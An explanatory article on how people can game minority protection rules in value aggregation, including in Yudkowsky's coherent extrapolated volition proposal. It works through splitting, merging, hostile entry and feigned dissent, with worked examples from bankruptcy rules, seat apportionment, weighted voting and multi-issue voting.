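# Gaming minority protections: strategic manipulation of minority status in rules that aggregate values

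## What minority protection rules are and how they can be gamed

A minority protection rule gives a group or person a share, weight or veto beyond what a head count would give them, because they are few. In the United States Senate, for example, every state has two seats, so a voter in Wyoming has far more say than a voter in California. Reserved seats in a parliament and supermajority requirements have a similar effect.

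When a rule gives small groups an advantage, people outside the minority it was meant to protect may try to obtain that advantage too. A large group can present itself as several small ones. People can claim objections they do not have, take part twice under different names, or create new people who will count on their side. Two related fields study these manoeuvres. Social choice theory examines methods for combining many people's preferences into one decision, and mechanism design looks for rules that still work when participants pursue their own interests.

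Most of that work concerns elections, auctions and budgets. The same problem arises in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do, but there the rules divide influence over the whole future.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI act on what people would want in common if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". He included the last condition because people form their views through contact with others.

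In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B even though his decision is box A. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man out of hatred, but he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. The AI would reason this way about each person, using a detailed model of their mind, and then combine the results.

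The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. Yudkowsky chose living humanity, then about six billion people. Whether anyone else belongs in the base is a separate dispute, which can be manipulated in its own ways. The word "coherent" limits the AI to acting where the extrapolated volitions agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the proposal, gives the example of a humanity that agrees on not wanting to be destroyed but disagrees about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the destruction without intervening in the choice of toppings.

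### How much a few dissenters count

Yudkowsky did not want the AI to combine conflicting volitions by majority vote. He wrote that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. He calls a preference "muddled" if it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and as they back their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less.

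Under his rule, it should also be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and the AI should need less consensus to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one. The process should be conservative about saying "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no.'" In his deliberately silly example, our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

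Under these rules, a small group is much more likely to succeed at preventing something than at bringing something about. The rules don't specify how small the group can be. The 10% figure is an illustration with no formula behind it, and Yudkowsky called muddle and its companion quantities ad hoc.

Arbital goes further, claiming that if a small part of the population strongly opposes a future in which people hurt animals, that part "should be decisive in preventing it". The mechanism is philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for different views bargain and vote, and a delegate who cares intensely about one question can use most of their limited influence on it. Vegans would therefore not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. The claim depends on the page's stated assumption that most people would not gain very much from hurting animals in a world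 with a superintelligence. If the majority also cared a great deal, the minority's intensity would no longer give it an advantage.

In the 2004 paper itself, Yudkowsky demoted the coherence rules two days after writing them. He now thought CEV should be only an "initial dynamic", a first process that works out what humanity would want to put in its place. The rules on coherence and dissent became "auxiliary dynamics", suited to a world in which people might like to live but not necessarily part of the first process. He reasoned that if every change to the rules requires a compromise, then so does getting rid of compromise, and a poor first draft might prove nearly impossible to replace. A sufficiently strong win should therefore perhaps be able to rewrite the process entirely. That would help humanity correct a programmer's mistake, but it also means that dissenters may not get a careful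 hearing when the majority chooses the permanent rules.

### The dispute over a bill of rights

Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20% of people turn out to be nice after extrapolation. The other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. Among the voters, only the 20% who object would suffer under this rule. The 80% might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%, or to ensure that they grow up selfish as well. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

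He refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, though it was the obvious remedy. An AI can learn that a right is inalienable only from people who perceive it as such, so if the extrapolated majority does not, the programmers would have to override that majority. He tested the idea by asking what advice he would give to programmers whose values he abhorred, using al-Qaeda as his example. He would tell them not to write their own list of rights into the machine, so he held himself to the same advice. He also doubted his competence and expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. Each added clause also makes the design more complex and more likely to contain an error.

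Christian Rovner, a correspondent, pressed Yudkowsky on this in the questions printed with the paper, saying he wanted a minority to have power only over themselves, not over everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that this, too, settles the structure of the future in advance. A world that begins with fixed protected spheres for individuals has no way back to a collective decision, he argued, whereas a collective process can later choose to create those spheres.

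The answer works if the majority is merely undecided about individual rights. It is weaker in the 80/20 case, where the collective process would never choose to protect the 20% and their disenfranchisement might be just as hard to undo. Yudkowsky offered them a guess that humanity's chosen successor to CEV would contain a bill of rights. He also offered a possible "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and can only approve it or switch the AI off.

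Thomas Cederborg called for firmer protection in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He considered a parliamentary version of CEV in which delegates must bargain as though a lottery over their votes would decide the outcome. A tiny number of fanatics who want everyone else to suffer then have great leverage, because the others will concede almost anything to avoid even a small chance of the worst outcome. An agent that gains bargaining power from genuinely wanting outcomes that are terrible for others is called a spoilant. Yudkowsky accepted the objection to the lottery in a note added to Arbital in 2023.

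Cederborg proposed counting a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if the person approves of counting it. This gives each individual a personal veto over matters that concern them, regardless of the size of any group. Rovner had feared that minorities would have too little power, whereas Cederborg was responding to a case in which a very small minority had too much.

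### Four kinds of protection, three parts of a rule

The proposals in this dispute protect people by different means, and the means matter for how people can exploit them. There are four kinds:

- A guaranteed share reserves a fixed portion for a group, such as 10 seats out of 100. Each newcomer to the group dilutes the portion, so existing members have a reason to keep others out.
- Extra weight makes each member count for more than one. Newcomers bring their own weight with them, and existing members have less reason to mind.
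- A veto lets a group or a person block a decision. One veto holder can be enough, and a veto does not shrink when other people acquire one as well.
- A minimum level sets a floor below which nobody in the protected class may fall. The total cost rises with the number of people who stand on the floor.

Lawyers make a coarser distinction, between protecting vulnerable groups through political power and protecting them through rights that courts enforce. *Rights and Votes*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, compares the two. James Madison thought a list of rights was the less effective. In the segregated South, the NAACP, the American civil-rights organisation, had to decide whether to put its resources into access to the ballot or into stronger substantive rights. Shares of seats, extra votes and most vetoes are forms of political power, while a minimum level is closer to a right. Both approaches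 restrain majorities, which has drawbacks even when nobody games the rules. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that liberal democracy needs limits on majorities but that such limits can also subvert it.

Every minority protection rule has three parts. The eligibility criterion decides who counts as a member of a protected minority, or who has a claim at all. The trigger is the condition that switches the protection on, such as a group size or a number of objectors. The benefit is what the protected people receive.

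A safeguard proposed on Arbital has all three parts in an unusual form. It addresses a version of the 80/20 worry in which 90% of humanity would be content to own artificial people as slaves. The AI first extrapolates everyone's volition, removing any worry about the check that follows. It then extrapolates the volition of only the people who contributed to building it, removing any calculation that a fallback plan would suit them better. This second volition can accept or reject the first result but can't amend it. The eligibility criterion is having contributed to the project, the trigger is a judgement by the contributors' extrapolated volition that the result is too horrible to allow, and the benefit is a veto. Anyone who wanted a share in the veto would first look at the eligibility criterion to see how little work counts as a contribution.

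### False reports and changed facts

A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever get an outcome they truly prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports. A rule that weighed the strength of preferences by asking people how strongly they felt would not be strategyproof. Members of the lukewarm 60% would claim to feel strongly, and the 10% would lose the advantage that Yudkowsky meant them to have.

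A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under several identities. A strategyproof rule may not be false-name-proof. For example, a majority vote between two options is strategyproof because nobody gains by voting for the option they like less, but someone who manages to vote twice can still change the result.

Both definitions concern what people report while the facts stay fixed. People can also change three kinds of relevant facts. They can change the groups, for instance when a church splits into two congregations that actually worship separately. They can change preferences, by genuinely convincing themselves or their followers of something new. And they can change the population, by having children or making copies of a mind. Nobody lies in any of these cases, so a strategyproof rule may offer no defence against them. It is also harder to say when such changes count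 as gaming. Churches split for sincere reasons, and most parents do not have children to influence an allocation. The manipulator has a different motive, but a rule based on group sizes and head-counts does not take motive into account.

The distinction between lying about one's wants and changing them is central to CEV, because the AI would read people's volitions from a model of their minds rather than from ballots. Lying should then achieve little, but changing one's wants could still affect the result. Yudkowsky touched on this temptation in the last answer of the 2004 paper. He wrote that he would enjoy knowing his own choices had played a part in the result, but did not want to see how, in case the knowledge led him to steer his vote towards "childishly chosen ends". His safeguard was that people cannot steer a process if they cannot see how their choices affect it. This is weaker than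 strategyproofness, which holds even when everyone knows exactly how the rule works.

### A running example

We can quantify these manoeuvres with a small invented example. One hundred people divide 100 units of something valuable, such as money, land or influence over an AI. Group A has 70 members, group B has 18 and group C has 12. A proportional rule would give each group one unit per member. The minority protection rule in force instead gives 1.5 units per member to any group with fewer than 20 members, and the rest to the others.

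| Group | Members | Proportional rule | Protection rule | Units per member under protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 55 | 0.79 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 27 | 1.50 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 18 | 1.50 |

The protection gives extra weight to groups with a size below 20. It takes 15 units from A and gives 9 to B and 6 to C. Any group below that size qualifies, with no test of whether it is a real group.

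A member of B or C gets nearly twice as much as a member of A. If one person leaves A and counts as a member of C, their share rises from 0.79 units to 1.5. C now has 13 members and receives 19.5 units, so its original members lose nothing by letting the newcomer in. The newcomer's gain comes from the 69 people left in A, whose shares each fall from about 0.786 units to 0.775.

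## Splitting and merging groups

A person who moves from A to C in the running example nearly doubles their share. People can also leave A together and found a new group, which doesn't require anyone to let them in.

### The running example, step by step

Suppose 19 members leave A and register as group D. Since D has fewer than 20 members, it receives 19 × 1.5 = 28.5 units. The same people received about 14.9 units as members of A. Their gain comes entirely from the 51 people still in A, since B and C still get 27 and 18 units. The protected groups now receive 73.5 units in total, which leaves A with 26.5, or 0.52 per person instead of 0.79.

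Anyone still in A now has more reason to leave. When 19 more people form group E, the protected groups have 68 members and claims of 102 units, which is more than there is to divide. The rule needs a provision for this case, and the simplest is to scale all protected claims down by the same factor, to about 1.47 units per person. This leaves nothing for the 32 people who stayed in A.

They only have to split in half to qualify as well. All 100 people then belong to protected groups. Their claims total 150 units and are scaled down to the 100 available, so everyone gets 1 unit. B and C lose the benefit of protection and receive 18 and 12 units, the same as under the proportional rule.

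| Stage | Units per head in B and C | Units per head in the new groups | Units per head in what is left of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.50 | – | 0.79 |
| 19 people have left | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.52 |
| 38 people have left | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0 |
| The last 32 have split too | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

A as a whole doesn't need to plan these splits, because each departure immediately benefits the people who leave. Those who started in A together hold 55 units both before and after the first departure. Their total rises to 55.9 after the second and to 70 once everyone has split. B and C lose 0.9 units at the second departure and 14.1 at the last one. The outcome is hard to reverse because if the last two halves of A reunited, their 32 members would again get nothing.

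### Why only proportional weights stop both moves

The sharp cut-off at 20 members might seem to be the problem, but smoother rules have it too. Suppose a rule gives a group of n members the weight w(n) and divides the benefit in proportion to weight. A group of a + b people can present itself as two groups, one of a people and one of b. This never raises its weight if, and only if, for all sizes a and b,

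w(a + b) ≥ w(a) + w(b).

Two groups that merge never gain weight if, and only if, the opposite inequality always holds:

w(a + b) ≤ w(a) + w(b).

If a rule is both splitting-proof and merging-proof, then w(a + b) = w(a) + w(b). Setting b = 1 gives w(a + 1) = w(a) + w(1). Starting from a = 1, this gives w(2) = 2·w(1), w(3) = 3·w(1), and in general w(n) = n·w(1). Every person then has the same weight regardless of their group, which is the proportional rule.

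If a rule always gives smaller groups more weight per head, every split increases a group's total weight, because both parts have more weight per head than the whole had. If a rule based on size alone never rewards splitting, a group twice as large as another must have at least twice the weight, so the rule can't give the smaller group more weight per head.

Square-root weights reward splitting even though they have no cut-off. A group of 100 has a weight of 10, or 0.1 per head, and a group of 25 has a weight of 5, or 0.2 per head. If the 100 people present themselves as four groups of 25, their combined weight is 20. As 100 groups of one, it is 100. In general, splitting into k equal parts multiplies the weight by √k. A flat bonus also rewards splitting. If every group counts as its membership plus 5, the 100 people have a weight of 105 together and 120 in four groups. Smoothing the rule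 can even give more groups a reason to split, since a group of 18 had nothing to gain from splitting under the original cut-off.

Yudkowsky's coherence rules count people and the strength of their wishes, so relabelling groups does not change the result. A parliament of delegates could be manipulated this way if every distinct view received a delegate, no matter how few people held it.

### Dividing an estate among claims

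The proof above covers rules in which a group's weight depends only on its own size, but A's share in the running example also depends on how many people are in protected groups. Economists have proved more general results for bankruptcy, where a fixed estate is too small to pay every creditor in full and a rule turns the list of claims into a list of awards. If each group is treated as a creditor and its head count as its claim, splitting a group is the same as splitting a claim. Real creditors can split a claim, as when a bank transfers part of it to subsidiaries, or merge claims, as when a husband and wife appear as one creditor.

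In this setting too, only the proportional rule is both merging-proof and splitting-proof. Successive authors have needed fewer additional conditions to prove it, as Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, recount:

- O'Neill (1982) assumed that the rule pays out the whole estate, ignores claimants' names and is continuous in the claims. He also assumed that adding a claimant with a claim of zero changes nothing for the others.
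- Chun (1988) showed that the condition about zero claims is redundant.
- De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, replaced continuity and the condition about names with the requirement that no award is negative.
- Ju and colleagues showed that it is enough to rule out manipulations by two claimants at a time. They also weakened the ban on negative awards to a mild condition: at least one claimant's award must have an upper or a lower limit over some range of claims. Their result needs at least three potential claimants, while the earlier ones assumed infinitely many.

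The core of de Frutos's argument is short when claims are whole numbers of people. If all groups but one merge, a rule that resists both merging and splitting gives them the same total as before, so the remaining group's award is also unchanged. That award therefore can't depend on how everyone else is organised. Splitting every group into single people also leaves each group's total unchanged. De Frutos proves that equal claimants must get equal awards under such a rule, so a group of n people receives n equal portions.

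The theorem doesn't require awards to stay below claims, so it also covers a rule that gives 27 units to B's 18 members. The rule in the running example distributes everything, never makes a negative award and isn't proportional, so it must be open to manipulation by splitting or merging, whatever its cut-off.

Assuming less freedom to manipulate does little to save a protective rule from the theorems. *Coalitional Manipulation on Communication Network* considers the more realistic case in which only people connected to each other can form a coalition, but the pairwise result requires only that pairs of groups can collude. Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, considered only merging and splitting by identical claimants. Resistance to these moves alone forces the proportional rule when claims are positive rational numbers, as head counts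 are.

A designer who is worried about only splitting or only merging has more rules to choose from. De Frutos gives the example of income tax, where a married couple may be able to file jointly but one taxpayer can't become two. Two well-known options are constrained equal awards, which gives every claimant the same amount, capped at their claim, and constrained equal losses, which takes the same amount off every claim, stopping at zero. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, point out that constrained equal awards protects small claimants, while constrained equal losses favours large ones.

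De Frutos shows that the equal awards rule is merging-proof and the equal losses rule is splitting-proof. The proof applies to all rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally, and divide the remainder in the same way if some claimants leave with their awards. Such a rule is merging-proof exactly when its awards are concave in the claim, meaning that each extra unit claimed brings no more than the one before. It is splitting-proof exactly when its awards are convex, meaning that each extra unit brings at least as much as the one before. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) arranges a family of rules along a single parameter. Rules below zero are only merging-proof, rules above zero are only splitting-proof, and the rule at zero is both.

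The Talmudic rule switches between the two principles. It applies equal awards to half of each claim if the estate is less than half of all claims, and equal losses if it is more. This makes splitting claims profitable when the estate is small relative to total claims, and merging them profitable when it is larger. In de Frutos's example, four creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400. If the estate is 400, the largest creditor gets 125, but would get 175 by splitting into two creditors who claim 200 each. If the estate is 700, the two smallest creditors get 50 and about 117, or about 167 together, but would get 200 by merging their claims.

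Groups can also move members around without changing the number of groups. Ju and colleagues consider claims of 1, 3 and 3 on an estate of 6. Under equal awards, the claimants get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second claimant transfers one unit of claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone gets 2. The first two together get 4 instead of 3.5, so a side payment can leave both better off.

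Under mild conditions, a rule is immune to such transfers only if it gives each group a fixed amount, which may depend on the group's name but not its size, and divides the rest in proportion to claims. Reshuffling members therefore does not change the share reserved for a named minority. Groups can still game the rule by splitting if the new group receives its own reserved share, so the rule needs a closed list of groups and some test for getting onto that list.

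All of these results assume that the total of the claims is fixed. Zumer and colleagues study claimants who inflate their claims, and find a weakness even in the proportional rule. In their model, each unit claimed has a cost, which is higher for false units than for true ones. Under the proportional rule, claiming one more unit can bring in almost a full unit of money or almost nothing, depending on what others claim, so any positive cost of proving a true claim will discourage some honest claims. For groups, inflating a claim would mean adding extra names to a membership list, which increases the number of persons rather than the number of groups.

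### Parties and seats

Seats in a parliament are whole numbers, so even a proportional system has to round, and the rounding can make it worthwhile for parties to merge or split. In *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems*, Balinski and Young (1977) studied this for divisor methods, which hand out seats one at a time. These methods divide each party's votes by a number that depends on how many seats it already has, and the party with the highest result gets the next seat. The Jefferson method, also known as d'Hondt, divides the votes of a party with *a* seats by *a* + 1. The method of smallest divisors, also known as Adams, divides them by *a*, so every party gets its first seat before any party gets a second.

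An apportionment method encourages coalitions if parties never lose seats in total by merging, and encourages schisms if they never gain seats in total by merging. Balinski and Young found that Jefferson's method is the only divisor method that encourages coalitions and never gives a party less than its exact share rounded down. The method of smallest divisors is the only one that encourages schisms and never gives a party more than its exact share rounded up.

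In their example, six parties compete for 36 seats with 27,744, 25,178, 19,947, 14,614, 9,225 and 3,292 votes. The table shows the results of both methods for these votes, and again after either the largest party splits into four equal parts or the second- and third-largest parties merge.

| | Seats under Jefferson | Seats under smallest divisors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest party, united | 11 | 10 |
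| Largest party, in four equal parts | 8 | 12 |
| Second and third parties, separate | 16 | 16 |
| Second and third parties, merged | 17 | 15 |

Smallest divisors is the more favorable method for small parties. Yet when the largest party splits into four, the four new parties together gain two seats, one of them from the smallest party, which falls from two seats to one.

Much less is at stake than in the running example, because parties can manipulate only the rounding. Balinski and Young note that if a method always rounds a party's exact share either up or down, a merger can't change the parties' combined total by more than two seats. *Asymptotic bias of some election methods* (2011) reports that under Jefferson's method, two small parties that form an alliance gain at most half a seat on average, and two large parties gain less.

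A joint gain also may not be enough to make partners merge. *Seat Allocation and Seat Bias under the Jefferson--D'Hondt Method* (2018) notes that coalition partners never lose seats in total by merging, but each may still lack a sufficient reason to join. The reverse happened in the first departure from A, when the 19 people who left gained a great deal while the total for everyone who began in A stayed the same.

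### Voting power that does not follow weight

In a council with weighted votes, a group of n people might have n votes. Splitting the group leaves its total weight unchanged but may change its power to decide an outcome, because power isn't always proportional to weight. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) measures power with two standard indices. If voters join a coalition one by one, a voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter turns the coalition from losing to winning. A voter's Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions that would lose without that voter, divided by the sum of these counts for all voters.

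Aziz and colleagues begin with three voters who have 2 votes each, so each has a third of the power. One of them then splits into two voters with 1 vote each. The effect depends on the quota, the number of votes a proposal needs:

- With a quota of 6, everyone must agree both before and after the split. Four equally powerful voters replace three, and the two halves together hold 1/2 instead of 1/3.
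- With a quota of 5, the other two voters now need only one of the halves. The combined power of the halves falls to 1/4 on the Banzhaf index and 1/6 on the Shapley–Shubik index.
- With a quota of 4, their combined power stays at 1/3.

Splitting in two can at most double a voter's power, and in large games it can nearly do so. It can also cut that power by a factor that grows with the number of voters. Aziz and colleagues proved that determining whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, because they also describe efficient methods for weights that are not too large, and a voter can work out the answer by hand when there are only four or five voters.

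The indices treat the two halves as independent voters. The loss of power is real if the halves do act independently or if the council pays its members according to the index. If one person secretly controls both halves, that person keeps the original voter's ability to block proposals. In the case with a quota of 5, they can still block every proposal by casting both halves' votes against it.

### Vetoes

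The same reasoning applies to minority protections that take the form of a veto. A group with a veto can already stop a proposal alone, so in the simplest case it gains nothing by splitting to get a second veto on the same question, though there are three exceptions.

The most important issue is eligibility. Suppose that groups with fewer than 20 members receive a veto instead of extra units, and that group A has 70 members and no veto. If five of them register as a separate group, that group can block any proposal, and if it wants the same things as the rest of A, all 70 people benefit. Under shares, a split left the people who stayed behind worse off, and each person had to join a small group to benefit, whereas one small group with a veto can benefit everyone who agrees with it. This makes a veto based on group size much easier to capture than a share.

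Splitting also benefits a group when vetoes are limited. If each group may use one veto a year, a group that divides in two can block two proposals a year. The inequality for splitting fails because each group has the same weight whatever its size.

The remaining exception is trade. Suppose a project needs the agreement of three veto holders, and its promoter offers them 30 units to share equally, so each gets 10. If one of them splits in two, each of the four holders gets 7.5 units, and the two halves collect 15 between them. The council with a quota of 6 works the same way, except that the gain there is in power rather than payment. The gain here depends on the promoter treating the halves as separate parties, because a promoter who knows that they always act together can offer them 10 units as a pair.

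None of these moves works against the personal veto Cederborg proposed, because it belongs to individuals and has no minimum or maximum group size.

### Merging to reach a minimum size

Many protections set a minimum group size, because a rule that reserved something for every group of two or three people would soon have nothing left to reserve. A minimum gives groups below it a reason to merge. Suppose that groups in the running example must have at least 10 members, as well as fewer than 20, to receive 1.5 units per head, and that C's 12 members really belong to two unrelated groups of 6.

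If the two groups register separately, neither qualifies. B takes 27 units, the remaining 82 people share 73, and each group of 6 gets about 5.3 units. If they register as one group of 12, they receive 18 units, or 9 for each original group, and the 70 members of A together lose about 7.3 units. Under such a rule, people in very small groups have reason to merge and people in large ones have reason to split, so the groups that register will tend to have between 10 and 19 members, regardless of the population's actual divisions.

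Merging is easiest when the benefit can be divided. Two unrelated groups can share 18 units of money without agreeing on anything else. If the benefit is a single reserved seat, they have to agree on one representative, and they may want opposite things. A false merger is then worth less to each group, although it may still be better than having no seat.

### Hostile entry

If protection has an upper size limit, outsiders can remove a group's protection by joining it. B has 18 members, two short of the limit. If one person leaves A for B, that person gets 1.5 units and B's original members lose nothing. If a second person follows, B has 20 members and no longer qualifies.

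C still receives its 18 units, and the other 88 people share the remaining 82, about 0.93 each. B's original 18 members drop from 27 units to 16.8, while the 70 people who began in A, including the two who moved, go from 55 to 65.2. Nobody needs to act out of malice, because the second person to move goes from about 0.78 units to 0.93, and everyone still in A gains just as much. Of the people who began in A, only the first to move has reason to regret the second move. If another eight people from A then join C, it also reaches 20 members, no group is protected any more and everyone gets 1 unit. Ten moves are enough to end the protection this way, whereas the splitting strategy required A to break up entirely.

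The people who join B could have earned more by founding a small group of their own. Hostile entry is therefore most attractive where the list of groups is closed but anyone can join a listed group. In that case the original 18 can escape only by expelling the newcomers. If the list is open, they can restore their 27 units by leaving and registering as a new group. The two newcomers would then be left as a group of two, which would itself qualify for protection if there were no minimum size.

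## Feigning dissent

People can also manipulate a rule without splitting or merging groups, by misreporting what they want. This is a particular problem for rules that compensate losers, because the only evidence that someone has lost is how they voted.

Suppose three voters decide three issues in turn. To prevent the same people from winning every time, each voter has a weight of 1/(1 + the number of issues they have won so far). The side with more weight wins, and a tie goes to the proposal. All three voters want proposals 1 and 2 to pass. On issue 3, voters 1 and 2 want one outcome and voter 3 wants the other.

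If everyone votes honestly, the first two proposals pass unanimously, each voter then has a weight of 1/3, and voter 3 loses issue 3 by two to one. The table shows what happens if voter 3 instead votes against the two proposals that everyone wants.

| Issue | Weight of voters 1 and 2 | Weight of voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | Proposal passes |
| 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1 | Tie, so proposal passes |
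| 3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1 | Voter 3 wins |

Voter 3 gets their preferred result on all three issues, despite losing two of them according to the reported votes. Voters 1 and 2 lose an issue they would have won.

This strategy is risky because issue 2 ends in a tie. If ties went against proposals, voter 3 would defeat a proposal that they wanted. Everyone would then have one recorded win and a weight of 1/2, so voter 3 would also lose issue 3, by 1 to 1/2. Voter 3 would get what they wanted on only one of the three issues, instead of the two they would have got by voting honestly.

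### How easy and how safe free-riding is

In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) call this manoeuvre free-riding, where a voter opposes an option they like because it will win without them. They studied two large families of rules. In the Thiele family, a voter's first win adds f(1) to an outcome's score, the second adds f(2), and so on, with no win adding more than the one before. The rule in the example, sequential proportional approval voting, belongs to this family, with f(i) = 1/i. The other family ranks voters by how many issues they have won and gives each position in the ranking its own weight. At one extreme, all the weight goes to the voter with the fewest wins.

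Voters can free-ride under every rule in both families except the utilitarian rule, which picks the most popular option on each issue and never compensates anyone.

The proof for the Thiele family needs only four voters. They agree on all the early issues and split two against two on the last, where the tie-break goes against voter 1. If voter 1 pretends to oppose an early proposal, it still passes three to one, but voter 1 now has more weight than the others and wins the last issue. This works if f falls at any point, however slightly. Under the rule in the example, two issues are enough, because the final tally is 1 + 1/2 against 1/2 + 1/2.

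Lackner and colleagues nevertheless argue that free-riding is less tempting than it looks, partly because it is hard to plan. Under rules that choose the outcomes of all issues together, even working out which outcomes win is NP-hard. Under rules that decide issues one at a time, the effect of a particular lie is easy to calculate. But under sequential proportional approval voting, deciding whether any set of such lies would benefit the voter is again NP-hard, and the voter would need to know everyone's preferences on every issue, including future ones. They concede that modern software can often solve such problems, so the difficulty does not rule out free-riding.

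Free-riding can also backfire, because a voter can't choose when the compensation arrives. In one of their examples, five voters use a rule that helps the voter with the fewest wins whenever it can. If voter 1 votes honestly, she gets what she wants on issues 2, 4 and 5. If she pretends to have lost issue 2, the rule compensates her on issue 3, but she then loses issues 4 and 5 on tie-breaks and ends up with two wins instead of three.

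To estimate the risk that free-riding backfires, Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections with 20 voters and 20 issues, and checked every opportunity for a voter to free-ride on a single issue. Of the lies that changed the voter's satisfaction, an average of 3.7% lowered it under sequential proportional approval voting, compared with 17.2% under sequential leximin, which favours the least satisfied voter, then the next least satisfied, and so on. They call this risk considerable. But under sequential proportional approval voting, about 96% of the lies that make a difference help the voter, so the risk may not deter them, although in a small group the other members might notice and disapprove.

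Rules that protect the worst-off more strongly also give voters more opportunities to gain by lying. In the simulations, successful free-riding became more common as rules moved from the utilitarian rule towards leximin. If leximin chooses all the outcomes together instead of one by one, free-riding can never hurt the free-rider.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Compensation is not the only feature that makes rules manipulable. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that almost every voting rule has this weakness. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

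- Voters rank the alternatives, with no ties, and may submit any ranking.
- The rule always picks exactly one winner, without using chance.
- At least three alternatives can win.

A rule of this kind is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the alternatives that can win.

If any of these conditions fails, other strategyproof rules may exist. With two alternatives, a majority vote is strategyproof. Other strategyproof rules can also exist when the rule uses lotteries or when voters' possible preferences are restricted. Approval voting, which seats the candidates with the most ticks, is strategyproof in elections for several seats if voters tick the candidates they approve of and want as many of them as possible to win. Ticking a disliked candidate can only help that candidate, and leaving out a liked one can only hurt that candidate's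 chances.

Approval voting gives minorities little protection, though. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) gives an example in which five voters approve a, b and c, and four approve only d. If there are three seats, they go to a, b and c, and almost half the voters have no representative.

### Proportional committees

Peters asked whether another rule could be both proportional and strategyproof, using a weak version of each property. His version of proportionality requires a rule that fills k seats to give a candidate a seat if at least 1/k of the voters approve only that candidate and no other voter approves the candidate. This requirement applies only when the voters divide neatly into parties, so that any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common. His version of strategyproofness requires that no voter can gain by leaving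 approved candidates off their ballot. A voter gains if they keep all the approved winners they would otherwise have had and add at least one more.

Proportional approval voting passes the first test but not the second. Suppose three voters approve a, b and c, two approve a, b and d, and there are three seats. The rule elects a, b and c. If one of the last two voters claims to approve only d, the rule elects a, b and d, all of whom that voter likes. The voter has feigned dissent about a and b, who would win anyway.

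Peters proved that no rule can do better if there are at least three seats, there are more candidates than seats, and the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats. He also assumed that candidates with no approvals don't win. He found the proof with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, and then extracted a version people can check by hand.

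The core case has three voters, three seats and four candidates. Suppose voter 1 approves a and b, voter 2 approves c, and voter 3 approves d. By proportionality, c and d get seats, and the last seat goes to either a or b. Since these two are interchangeable, assume it goes to a. Two kinds of step follow:

1. Voter 2 now approves a as well as c. The winners must still be a, c and d, or voter 2 could get a better result by leaving a off again.
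2. Voter 1 now approves only b. By proportionality, b and d get seats. The third winner can't be a, because voter 1 would then have gained by dropping a, so it must be c.

Repeating these steps with different voters and candidates leads through 14 sets of ballots, each with only one possible result. In the last set, voter 1 approves a and b, voter 2 approves c, voter 3 approves a and d, and the winners must be a, b and c. But if voter 3 drops a, the ballots are the same as at the start, and a, c and d win. Voter 3 gains d by dropping a, so the rule is not strategyproof.

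The condition on the number of voters matters because the solver found rules with both properties for some small electorates whose size isn't a multiple of the number of seats, k. Peters showed that these exceptions disappear for electorates of at least k² voters if the threshold for a seat falls from 1/k of the voters to any share above 1/(k + 1).

Many minority protection rules give small groups more seats per head than large ones, a principle known as degressive proportionality. According to the survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), rules that follow this principle are the most manipulable.

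### Sharing a budget fairly

Seats are indivisible, so one might hope to avoid the conflict by dividing something continuous, such as money or broadcasting time. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, studied this problem for people who either like or dislike each project, and who care only about the total share that goes to projects they like. They considered two standards of fairness:

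- Individual fair share: with n people, at least 1/n of the budget goes to projects that a given person likes.
- Unanimous fair share: if a group has identical preferences, the share that goes to projects it likes is at least as large as the group's share of the population.

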